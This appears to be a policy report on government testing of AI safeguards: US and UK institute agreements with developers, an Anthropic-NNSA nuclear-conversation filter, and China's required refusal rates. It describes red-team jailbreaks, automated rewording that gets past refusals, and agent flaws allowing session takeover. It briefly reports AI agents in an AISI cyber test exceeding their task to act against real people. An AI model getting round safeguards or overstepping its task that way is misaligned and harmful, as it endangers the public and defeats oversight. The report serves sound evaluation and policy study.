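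Joint research can give a government its own tests. In February 2025 the American institute made a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first result, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 leading models on it. They typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two thirds correctly. Even when a model identified a question as having a possible harmful use, it usually answered anyway, and models weren't more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. But the agreement with Scale doesn't oblige the developers of those models to act on the results.

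### From two developers to five

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST's announcement doesn't list the models or separate the tests done before release from those done after, so it's unclear what share of the important models CAISI tested before release.

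The government technology news site MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The announcement doesn't specify which terms changed, but it stresses national security, whereas the 2024 announcement was mostly about safety. It also adds that the agreements help the government understand international competition in AI. Access before release still continued after a change of president, which was far from certain because either side could abandon the arrangement without penalty. An executive order in June 2026 added a separate voluntary scheme for early access.

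*Updates on AISI's work*, an index of AISI's publications, shows that by February 2024 the institute had begun testing models before their release. In April 2024 it agreed with the American institute to test models jointly and share access and findings. By the end of the year the two had published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. AISI and CAISI each announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day. AISI's covers tests of dangerous abilities, tests of safeguards, and research on how society can withstand misuse.

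The two institutes have somewhat different jobs. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the collaborations are meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help leading developers make their systems more secure. CAISI has similar aims, but it is also the industry's main point of contact in the American government. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments as one of the institute's tasks. Companies may be more willing to open their systems to an institute that also defends their interests abroad, but that role gives the institute a reason not to embarrass them.

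### One round of testing and repair

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the most complete description of a full round of testing. It covers AISI's tests of the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user.

The work began in May 2025. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. AISI could also read the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, which helped it see why those models had missed something. OpenAI switched off individual safeguards on request so that AISI could test the others separately. It also disabled the system that bans accounts so that testers could keep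 using theirs.

AISI's team of specialists in biosecurity and in attacking AI systems then looked for universal jailbreaks, both by hand and with automated tools. They attacked the whole product as well as the model's individual answers.

AISI sent its findings privately to OpenAI in more than a dozen detailed reports. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations for further tests based on these findings.

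Depending on the fault, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, changed how it enforced its rules, or trained the filters further. For example, AISI found configuration faults that let harmful material into or out of the product without any filter detecting it, and OpenAI fixed them.

AISI then attacked the repaired system, and the process repeated through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI, AISI judged that the complete system had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but only by using sophisticated techniques and after triggering many warnings. An ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing.

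OpenAI fixed two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of receiving CAISI's report. CAISI had used early access to learn how the product was built, and attacked it after release. In certain circumstances, the flaws would have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then found a way to combine the flaws with another type of attack, and the combination worked about half the time. The likely victim was the agent's own user, so the repair protected customers from outsiders but did not stop customers from misusing the model.

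Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its constitutional classifiers, the filters that screen requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers tried models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, and could see how the filters scored their attempts. They found weaknesses before and after release. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because patching that single attack would have left related ones open. Anthropic doesn't say how many weaknesses the testers found or how long the repairs took. When it published its account, it was still improving its safeguards in response to another universal jailbreak, which the testers had recently produced with an automated system.

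Both institutes endorsed these accounts, and NIST credited the work with "concrete security improvements". But all four organisations had an interest in presenting the collaboration as a success, and none published a list of the weaknesses that remained. Still, the accounts are detailed enough to make the repairs credible, particularly where a company admits that its own defences had failed.

### How much effort it takes to defeat safeguards

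AISI's measurements of how long experts take to bypass safeguards are the closest thing to an independent check on whether safeguards are improving. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that this time rose from 10 minutes for one leading system to more than seven hours for another, about a 40-fold increase. The experts still bypassed the safeguards of every system tested.

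The stronger system also required more skill to attack, because the expert had to invent a new jailbreak rather than find and apply one that was already public. Both attacks worked about equally well, getting the models to comply with most of the biological misuse requests they should have refused. AISI warns that a model's answer to such a request isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be wrong or a novice may be unable to use it.

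The fortyfold increase is close to a best case because it comes from biological misuse, which developers guard against more heavily than almost anything else. Biological misuse is also easier to guard against, because questions about making a pathogen more dangerous have few innocent uses, unlike questions about weaknesses in software. Even within biology, AISI found that the safeguards of two recent models from different developers took very different amounts of expert time to break. The safeguards of open-weight models took about as little time to break as those of the worst-defended closed models.

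AISI attributes the progress on the best systems to better safety training, extra monitoring, and more work on finding and quickly repairing universal jailbreaks. The testing agreements contribute to the work on jailbreaks, but the other two improvements might well have happened without them. AISI didn't name the systems it compared, so outsiders can't check whether the stronger one had been through more rounds of government testing.

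The hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak can also understate a model's protection, because testers can keep trying without being banned and criminals may not be able to. But if someone finds a jailbreak in seven hours and publishes it, other people can use it in minutes, so the hours can overstate protection too. Fixing jailbreaks quickly therefore matters almost as much as making them hard to find. Now that AISI has automated the search for universal jailbreaks, the hours a human expert needs may no longer be a good guide to how difficult an attack is for a well-equipped group.

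*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-governmental AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300. The gap between the developers is hard to dismiss, although withstanding one test doesn't mean that a model is unbreakable.

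All four developers had an agreement with CAISI when FAR.AI published its results in July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had been working under theirs for nearly two years, and xAI and Google DeepMind had signed in May. The pattern in the results could arise because long collaboration with government testers makes safeguards stronger, or because the developers that cared most about safeguards signed first, as seems to have happened with the White House pledge. Google's result fits the first explanation rather poorly, because AISI was already testing some of its models in 2025.

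FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that at least one developer already uses. If FAR.AI is right that these are enough to strengthen the weakest safeguards, the weaker developers don't need new research to catch up, and a government could ask for those defences by name in its next agreement.

### From repaired weaknesses to prevented harm

Repairing a weakness changes a product that many people use, so these repairs are better evidence of an effect than anything available for the public pledges. It is harder to establish whether the developer would have made the same repairs without the agreement. The evidence that the agreement made a difference is strongest for the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, because OpenAI had released the product without noticing them. Someone else might have reported the flaws later, but CAISI at least got them repaired sooner.

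The case that AISI's testing made a difference is weaker for the safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI had several other groups attacking them, and its testing campaigns came to more than 5,000 hours, so some of those testers might have found what AISI found. Anthropic argues that public rewards for reporting weaknesses and testing by specialist teams complement each other. The rewards bring in many varied reports, while a specialist team with deep access finds subtle faults that require a lot of technical knowledge to detect. If so, the institutes contribute mainly by finding a class of weakness that nobody else would have discovered soon.

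Criminals are least likely to exploit the faults that only a privileged tester can find. OpenAI acknowledges that AISI's access to non-public tools and information revealed some failures that malicious users would have found much harder to discover. Fixing a weakness prevents an incident only if somebody would otherwise have discovered it, used it before anyone else reported it, gotten useful help from the model, and had no equally good alternative. No one has counted how often all of that would have happened, and neither the companies nor the institutes claim to have.

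A developer could do part of the count by repairing a weakness and then searching its stored conversations for earlier attempts to use it. Any attempts it found would show that the weakness had been dangerous in practice, while finding none would suggest that the repair had come early enough. Neither company's account mentions such a search. Even a complete search would be little help in judging protection against rare catastrophes.

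### No power to delay a release

NIST's 2024 and 2026 announcements don't mention any power to delay or block a release. CAISI gives feedback, and the 2026 announcement describes the resulting changes as "voluntary product improvements". A developer that receives a serious warning the day before a launch can therefore launch anyway. Its own safety framework may require it to wait, but the developer decides what the framework requires.

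Developers also decide which models to submit and how much access to give. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests that companies run themselves or commission from firms they have chosen. This is overstated, since CAISI and AISI are government testers. But the objection partly applies to them too, because they need developers' permission to test and so have to stay on good terms with them.

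The announcements set no minimum time for a test. NIST presents the agreements' loose drafting as an advantage because they need to keep up with rapid changes in AI. But short tests can miss a lot. OpenAI and Anthropic both write that continuing work uncovers more than a single evaluation before release does. AISI has also found that how capable a model appears depends on how much computing it can use during a test. A hurried test that allows little computing could therefore make a model look safer than it is.

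Tests become too easy as models improve. AISI wrote in its 2025 report that models rarely got past the first stages of one of its cyber ranges, networks of computers built to resemble a real target. A year later, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI had built. When a model beats the hardest test, the testers know it is at least that capable but can't tell how much more it could do. They need a harder test before the next model arrives, and building one takes skilled people.

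CAISI, the American institute, is short of staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes it as tiny and without a permanent leader, although it had announced a new director, Chris Fall, only six months before. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House. A White House official cited coordination problems. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that staff had been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about CAISI's independence. Closer ties to the White House might make companies take CAISI's warnings more seriously. They could also make it easier for politicians to soften a warning about a company they favour or exaggerate one about a company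 they dislike.

AISI is larger, with more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, but its capacity isn't guaranteed either. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone well beyond their task and used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its most dangerous cyber tests and could resume most of its testing only around the beginning of October, after it had restricted internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Pausing was responsible, but it meant that for weeks the best-equipped government tester in Europe could not run some of its most important tests, while companies could still release models.

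The companies propose to address these weaknesses by giving the institutes more resources. OpenAI argued in a 2026 policy statement that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems and that new legislation should strengthen CAISI, because no American state has the same expertise and access. Strengthening CAISI would help with staffing and time, but developers would still decide whether to release their systems unless the law also changed who makes that decision.

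### What secrecy protects

The public sees only a small part of the results. In December 2025, after AISI had tested more than 30 models, its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explained that the institute had until then shared its results mainly within government and with the companies. The full report does not name the systems whose safeguards it compares, so a hospital or school choosing between chatbots can't tell from it which one took seven hours to break and which took 10 minutes.

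AISI has since published evaluations of named models, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, though these mainly covered what the models could do in cyberattacks. The Associated Press reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research. NIST still lists new testing guidance and assessments of Chinese models, so the missing results are mostly for the American models that the agreements cover. The administration finished designing voluntary cyber tests in August 2026, but the official who announced them did not immediately explain what they would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

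A good argument for some of this secrecy is that confidentiality lets developers be candid with testers. Anthropic gave the testers the design of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities, and detailed lists of what its filters prohibit, and found that this let them concentrate on likely weak points and find more vulnerabilities. AISI also credits its results to non-public tools and information from both companies. A developer would probably share much less if it expected all of this to appear in a public report. Publishing an unrepaired jailbreak would also help the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

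The argument for secrecy is much weaker once the developer has repaired the fault. Security researchers commonly keep a software flaw secret while the maker fixes it and publish it afterwards. In September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far this practice could work for AI safeguards. A developer could also disclose how many weaknesses the testers reported, how long each repair took, and whether it released the model with any still open, since none of this would tell an attacker how to get in. OpenAI has already published two of these figures, about a dozen reports from AISI and a one-day repair for CAISI, apparently without harming its security or its relations with either institute.

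## A nuclear weapons filter built with the US government

Under the testing agreements, officials look for weaknesses in a model and leave the developer to fix them. In one case, a government agency also supplied expertise for a new safeguard. In August 2025, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, announced a filter that detects conversations with Claude about developing such weapons.

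### Why neither side could build it alone

A nuclear engineering student and someone who wants to build a bomb may ask about the same physics. An expert can often tell them apart by the details they ask for, but in the United States much of that expertise is secret. *AI "Born Secret"?*, by Zhang and Henderson, explains that under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if they worked it out from public sources. In 1979 the government won a court order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb. The writer had used public information, but the government argued that putting certain concepts together for the first time was dangerous.

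Language models also combine information from many public sources. Zhang and Henderson think a model that gave instructions for a nuclear weapon might well break the same law, so Anthropic had a legal reason to prevent such answers. But a company working only from public knowledge may miss dangerous questions that look harmless, or may block harmless ones. The NNSA had experts who could sort the questions, but Anthropic couldn't give them its users' conversations because it had to protect users' privacy.

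### How the two sides shared what they knew

The partnership began in April 2024. Working in a secure environment, NNSA staff spent a year trying to get Claude models to reveal dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) notes that a presidential memorandum of October 2024 called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. The partnership was already six months old by then, so the memorandum can't have started it.

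The NNSA used these tests to draw up a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that it could share with Anthropic's staff, so Anthropic could use the experts' judgement without learning all the secrets behind it.

Anthropic turned the list into a filter. To test it without using real conversations, the company took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, each labeled harmful or benign. It ran them through the filter and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked that the filter's scores matched the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the filter based on the agency's comments and repeated the cycle. The company found that the hardest part was working within both sides' restrictions on sharing information,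 rather than the technical work.

This arrangement solved the privacy problem, but the NNSA's experts judged only artificial conversations. They could not see whether real users asked about weapons in ways that neither side had thought of.

### What a test of about 300 prompts can show

The filter detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms on the benign ones. It labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The test set contained "more than 300" prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

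Anthropic's account doesn't give the number of prompts of each kind, but the percentages allow an estimate. If *h* is the harmful share of the test set, all the errors come from that share, so

0.052 × *h* = 0.038,

which makes *h* about 73%. A set of about 315 prompts, with 230 harmful ones, 85 benign ones and 12 misses, fits all the published figures.

With 230 harmful prompts, chance alone could move the detection rate by several points. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) runs from about 91% to 97%, so the filter might miss between about 3% and 9% of such prompts.

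The filter flagged none of the 85 benign prompts, which is compatible with any false-alarm rate from zero to about 3.5%. A filter that wrongly flagged 3.5% of benign prompts would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 85 (0.965⁸⁵ ≈ 0.05). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 benign prompts without a single false alarm.

This matters because almost everyone who asks about nuclear subjects has an innocent reason. Suppose the filter screens a million innocent conversations and 100 dangerous ones, and catches about 95 of the dangerous ones. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it also flags 1,000 innocent conversations, so about one flag in 12 is correct. With a rate of 3.5%, it flags 35,000 innocent conversations, and only about one flag in 370 is correct. A small team could review all the flagged conversations in the first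 case but would struggle in the second, and the published test results are consistent with either rate.

These ranges also apply only if real conversations resemble the test prompts. Anthropic describes the prompts as clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, which are easier to sort than ambiguous ones. It doesn't mention any jailbreaks among them, or a set of prompts that it held back while adjusting the filter. If it measured the final rates on prompts it had already used to make adjustments, the rates are probably too high. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used artificial prompts both to train and to test the filter.

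### The trial on real conversations

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the filter on some of Claude's traffic as an experiment. It found real conversations "more complex and surprising" than the artificial ones, but judged that the filter still performed well. It published no detection or false-alarm rates for the trial.

The filter raised false alarms in live use. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some conversations in which people were only discussing those events. Anthropic corrected these errors with a second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together for more context. A test set with more conversations about current affairs might have revealed the problem earlier.

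The successful detections that Anthropic describes were of deliberately worrying prompts that members of its own red team sent as part of their routine work, without knowing that the filter was running. This was a fair test because the testers had no reason to make their prompts easy to detect, but it doesn't show that the filter has stopped anyone who wanted a weapon.

A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) still included no nuclear case. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm that include biology and conventional weapons. This is weak evidence that nuclear misuse is rare, since the company chose the most notable cases and didn't publish a full count. It might also have good reasons to keep a nuclear case confidential.

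The share of traffic that a filter checks matters as much as its accuracy. If Anthropic had checked one conversation in ten at random, the filter would have had about a 9.5% chance of catching any one dangerous conversation. Someone who held 20 such conversations would have had about an 86% chance of being flagged at least once, assuming the chances were independent. Partial coverage can therefore work fairly well against a long project, though it would usually miss someone who asked a single question.

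Gaps in coverage can also be accidental. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's separate biological filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. An agreement that specified only a detection rate would not have revealed this gap.

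### How much a nuclear filter can prevent

The strongest reason to expect little from the filter is that building a nuclear weapon takes more than information. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs, held workshops with nuclear security experts. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), the Forum's resulting update, concludes that a would-be attacker's main obstacle is getting suitable nuclear material, not a lack of knowledge. Governments already guard this material with several independent layers of protection. The Forum suggests that testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites may make more sense than concentrating on what AI models can do.

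A historical case supports this conclusion, though the conclusion is also convenient for AI companies because it leaves more of the work to others. Zhang and Henderson recount that in 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information. He concluded that governments needed stronger controls on plutonium. If a student could get that far without a language model, a determined person who is refused a model's help still has other sources, though the work may take longer.

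The experts at the Forum's workshops worried most about the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities. A model could help with either by piecing together public information about a site or by writing messages to deceive its staff. The NNSA's indicators concern weapons development, so a filter built on them may well miss these requests.

States are the most likely builders of nuclear weapons, and because they have their own physicists, they might want a model mainly for ordinary engineering, software and purchasing. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report shows how hard it is to spot such work on conventional weapons. A man at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses, and each of his requests looked mundane by itself. A group in Yemen split its work on guided rockets across many sessions, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked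 many but not all of its requests. In discussing biology, the company concludes that a filter can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical fields where the same knowledge has good and bad uses. Nuclear technology is also such a field, although it has far fewer innocent users than biology.

The usual reply is that even a tiny reduction in the chance of a nuclear attack is worth having if it costs little. Suppose an attack would do $1 trillion of harm and the filter costs $1 million a year to build, run and review. The filter pays for itself if it lowers the yearly probability of an attack by more than one in a million (10⁶ ÷ 10¹² = 10⁻⁶). A filter with modest accuracy could do that even if it only delayed one group for a few months.

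The weakness of this argument is that nobody can measure a change of one in a million, so it could justify almost any cheap precaution. It also leaves out the other work that NNSA's scarce specialists could do in a year spent testing Claude, such as securing nuclear material. The case for the filter is stronger now that it exists, because the specialists have done most of their work and running the filter probably costs little.

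Other critics object to the choice of problem. Before the filter existed, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argued in *Mind the Gap* that concern about hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear misuse had crowded out discussion of how armed forces already use AI for surveillance and choosing targets. The partnership doesn't address those uses, because it restricts Claude's users and not what governments do with models. That is a fair complaint about priorities, but it doesn't show that the filter doesn't work.

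### Whether the filter spread, and whether it will last

Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and called the partnership a "blueprint" for other developers. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the members had already signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

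There is little public evidence that other developers have adopted a similar filter. The Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 update mentions filters as one possible safeguard but reports no other company using one built with the NNSA. It also describes substantial uncertainty about which further measures are necessary and which industry should take them. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* explains that it releases material on nuclear threats only after careful review, so other members may have adopted the filter without announcing it.

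Even if every member adopted the method, it would not reach all developers. Zhang and Henderson point out that private conversations with the government may work for a handful of large companies, but smaller ones need a clear process for getting their models evaluated. Filters are also far less useful for open-weight models.

The partnership also depends on good relations between the company and the government. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. An NNSA spokesperson told the trade publication Exchange Monitor that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Anthropic and American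 agencies continued some security testing that year despite the dispute, but it is unclear whether the NNSA still works on the filter.

Anthropic can keep running the filter without the agency because it already has the indicators, but it would lose the experts' help in updating them as models improve and users find new ways to ask. In July 2026 the company was recruiting its own analysts to work on nuclear, chemical and biological misuse, according to *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026). These analysts could take over much of the routine review but could not replace the NNSA's access to classified information.

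## China's required refusal rates

The White House pledge and the testing agreements let developers decide how often a model should refuse. In China, the government sets a minimum refusal rate. Companies must meet it to register a public AI service and operate legally, so it isn't a voluntary agreement.

### Registration

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains that the measures' strictest procedure applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Before opening such a service to the public, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In 2024, 238 services did so. Companies that break the rules face penalties under China's cybersecurity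 and data laws.

China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, set out the details of the assessment in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. A company may assess itself or hire an outside firm, and it submits the report when it registers. If it assesses itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal matters must sign the report. A company that fails some items can report that it partially meets the requirements and explain how it will meet the rest.

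According to an account cited by Pan and Xu, the CAC also had special teams audit models, with a strong focus on how they answered politically sensitive questions.

### The question banks and the limits

TC260 lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the state's image, and promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of other people's rights such as privacy, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

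For the refusal test, a company writes one bank of questions that its model should refuse and another that it should answer. The refusal bank must include at least 20 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. The other bank must include questions on China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, and on subjects such as gender and health, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything about China. A separate test checks whether the model's answers contain any of the 31 risks.

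| Test | Minimum bank | Minimum sample | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden questions | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Permitted questions | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Content of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% free of the listed risks |

A national standard replaced these requirements with nearly identical ones on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) has the 90% limit in its main text, but the two refusal limits are in an appendix marked "for reference". The main text requires only that a model refuse obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to obtain illegal content, and answer everything else. The practical difference may be small, since assessors who follow the appendix must mark a model as non-compliant if it misses either limit.

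### What a 95% refusal rate measures

Suppose a model refuses 475 of 500 forbidden questions, or 95%. If the questions are a random sample of everything forbidden that users might ask, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.019,

or about 1.9 percentage points either way. With the minimum sample of 300 questions, it is about 2.5 points.

This uncertainty gives companies a reason to aim above the required refusal rate. In a test of 300 questions, a model may answer no more than 15. A model with a true refusal rate of 93% would pass about 10% of the time, one with a rate of exactly 95% about 57% of the time, and one with a rate of 97% about 98% of the time. The simplest way for a company to make sure it passes is to train the model to refuse more, which will probably also make it refuse more of the questions it should answer.

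A model can also have a high average refusal rate while failing completely on one subject. If 20 of a bank's 500 questions concern terrorism and extremism, a model that answered all 20 and refused the rest would score 96%.

The test also uses direct questions, but a determined user can keep trying. With a 95% refusal rate, at least one of 20 independent tries would succeed about 64% of the time. TC260's 2024 document limited repeated tries by requiring companies to act, for instance by suspending service, when a user entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets each company choose how many such entries trigger action.

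In practice, a model tends to treat the same question in the same words alike, so if the 5% it answers is made up of a few questions that it always answers, repeating one that it refuses will achieve little. Changing the wording works better. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to reword political requests that Chinese models had refused in English, with up to 64 attempts at each. In preliminary results, the search got an answer to 74.5% of them. Across all the models they tested, those that refused most were not the hardest to get around.

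A model that scores well on known questions may not do as well on new ones. The company writes the questions, so it can train its model on the ones the model gets wrong. The 2025 standard encourages companies to collect questions that produce risky answers, use them to improve the model, and then test it again. This is a sensible way to fix faults, but a later score on the same questions is almost worthless as evidence of how the model handles others. Companies must update their question banks every month, which helps only if they test the model on the new questions before training on them.

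Tests by outsiders suggest that high refusal rates often carry over to new requests. *ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of models used in education, includes 250 newly written requests that a model should refuse, covering both political content and more universal harms. Three of the four general-purpose Chinese models refused between 94.7% and 99.0% of them. The fourth, ByteDance's Doubao, refused 61.1%.

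Companies add filters to their chat services, so a service can block more than its model refuses. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) tested five Chinese chat services with 80 sensitive questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. Four of the services, including Doubao, consistently blocked certain questions as soon as they received them. Filters on the answers were much less consistent, and sometimes acted only after nearly the whole answer had reached the user's computer. A regulator therefore needs to know whether a refusal rate describes the model alone or the whole service.

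### Political requests

Pan and Xu asked nine models from 2023 and 2025 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time, while the five foreign models refused no more than 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology or general caution can't fully explain the difference.

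The paper does not claim that regulation caused the difference in refusal rates. The Chinese model that refused least, ChatGLM, was also the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. This is consistent with the rules increasing refusals, but one model is very little evidence, and ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain its openness. The CAC provides more direct evidence in its own account of a 2025 enforcement campaign, reporting that companies such as 360 improved their models' ability to block politically sensitive and pornographic content. Together, this evidence makes it likely that the rules changed what companies did, which is more than anyone has shown for the White House pledge.

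To test more precisely what triggers a refusal, Liu and colleagues wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of those about a foreign democracy and 29% of those about an invented place. Kimi, for example, explained how to organise a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it directed the user to official channels. American models showed the same pattern more weakly, refusing 23% of the requests about China and none about the foreign democracy.

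The models refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the aim was to support the government. The Chinese models refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in the government's favour and 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. The models could usually tell criticism from mobilisation when asked to classify the requests, so they didn't refuse because they misunderstood them.

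That 42% looks hard to reconcile with the 5% limit on refusing permitted questions, and with Jiang and colleagues' finding that every model answered at least 98% of harmless questions. The likely explanation is that the limit applies only to questions in the company's permitted bank. The bank must include questions about China's political system, but it doesn't have to include requests for help in criticising that system. A company can therefore meet the limit even if its model refuses many requests for help with lawful speech.

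Counting refusals becomes less reliable when the language changes. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese than in English, although the difference between languages was smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about a foreign country shrank by 42 percentage points. But the models deflected more, for example by pointing to official channels or giving heavily qualified answers. An inspector who counted only explicit refusals would miss these deflections, which made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English.

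A model can also follow the official line without refusing. CAISI found in late 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty and found that language made no difference for two of the six Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max, which scored zero out of ten in both languages.

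### Dangerous requests

Jiang and colleagues compared political and other region-specific content with requests involving privacy violations, illegal activity and dangerous instructions. Chinese models refused more of both than American models did, but the difference was 28.9 points larger for the region-specific content. Liu and colleagues found a difference in the same direction between political and other harmful requests. But with only eight models, a gap that large could easily have arisen by chance.

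Chinese models do much worse when users try to get around their safeguards. NIST reported that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Results for newer models are mixed. In the jailbreak tests of Jiang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Doubao scored 100% for safety. Two DeepSeek models and GLM-5.1 scored between 43% and 71%, although they had refused almost everything when asked directly. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 54%, so this weakness isn't confined to Chinese models.

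*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found that most leading models almost never gave harmful answers to requests made without a jailbreak, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so 11.67% of the time. A July 2026 assessment by UK AISI and CAISI found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, didn't stop it from trying to break into systems in a test. The institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for the same tests, so the result doesn't show which country's safeguards work better.

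### Protecting people and controlling speech

The Chinese government presents its rules as safety measures. The national standard's introduction refers to new cybersecurity risks and an urgent need for basic protections. The Interim Measures also aim to encourage innovation and protect privacy. Some requirements clearly serve people who use AI or could suffer from its misuse. Models must not promote terrorism or ethnic hatred, companies must protect personal information, and parents must be able to limit how long children use a service.

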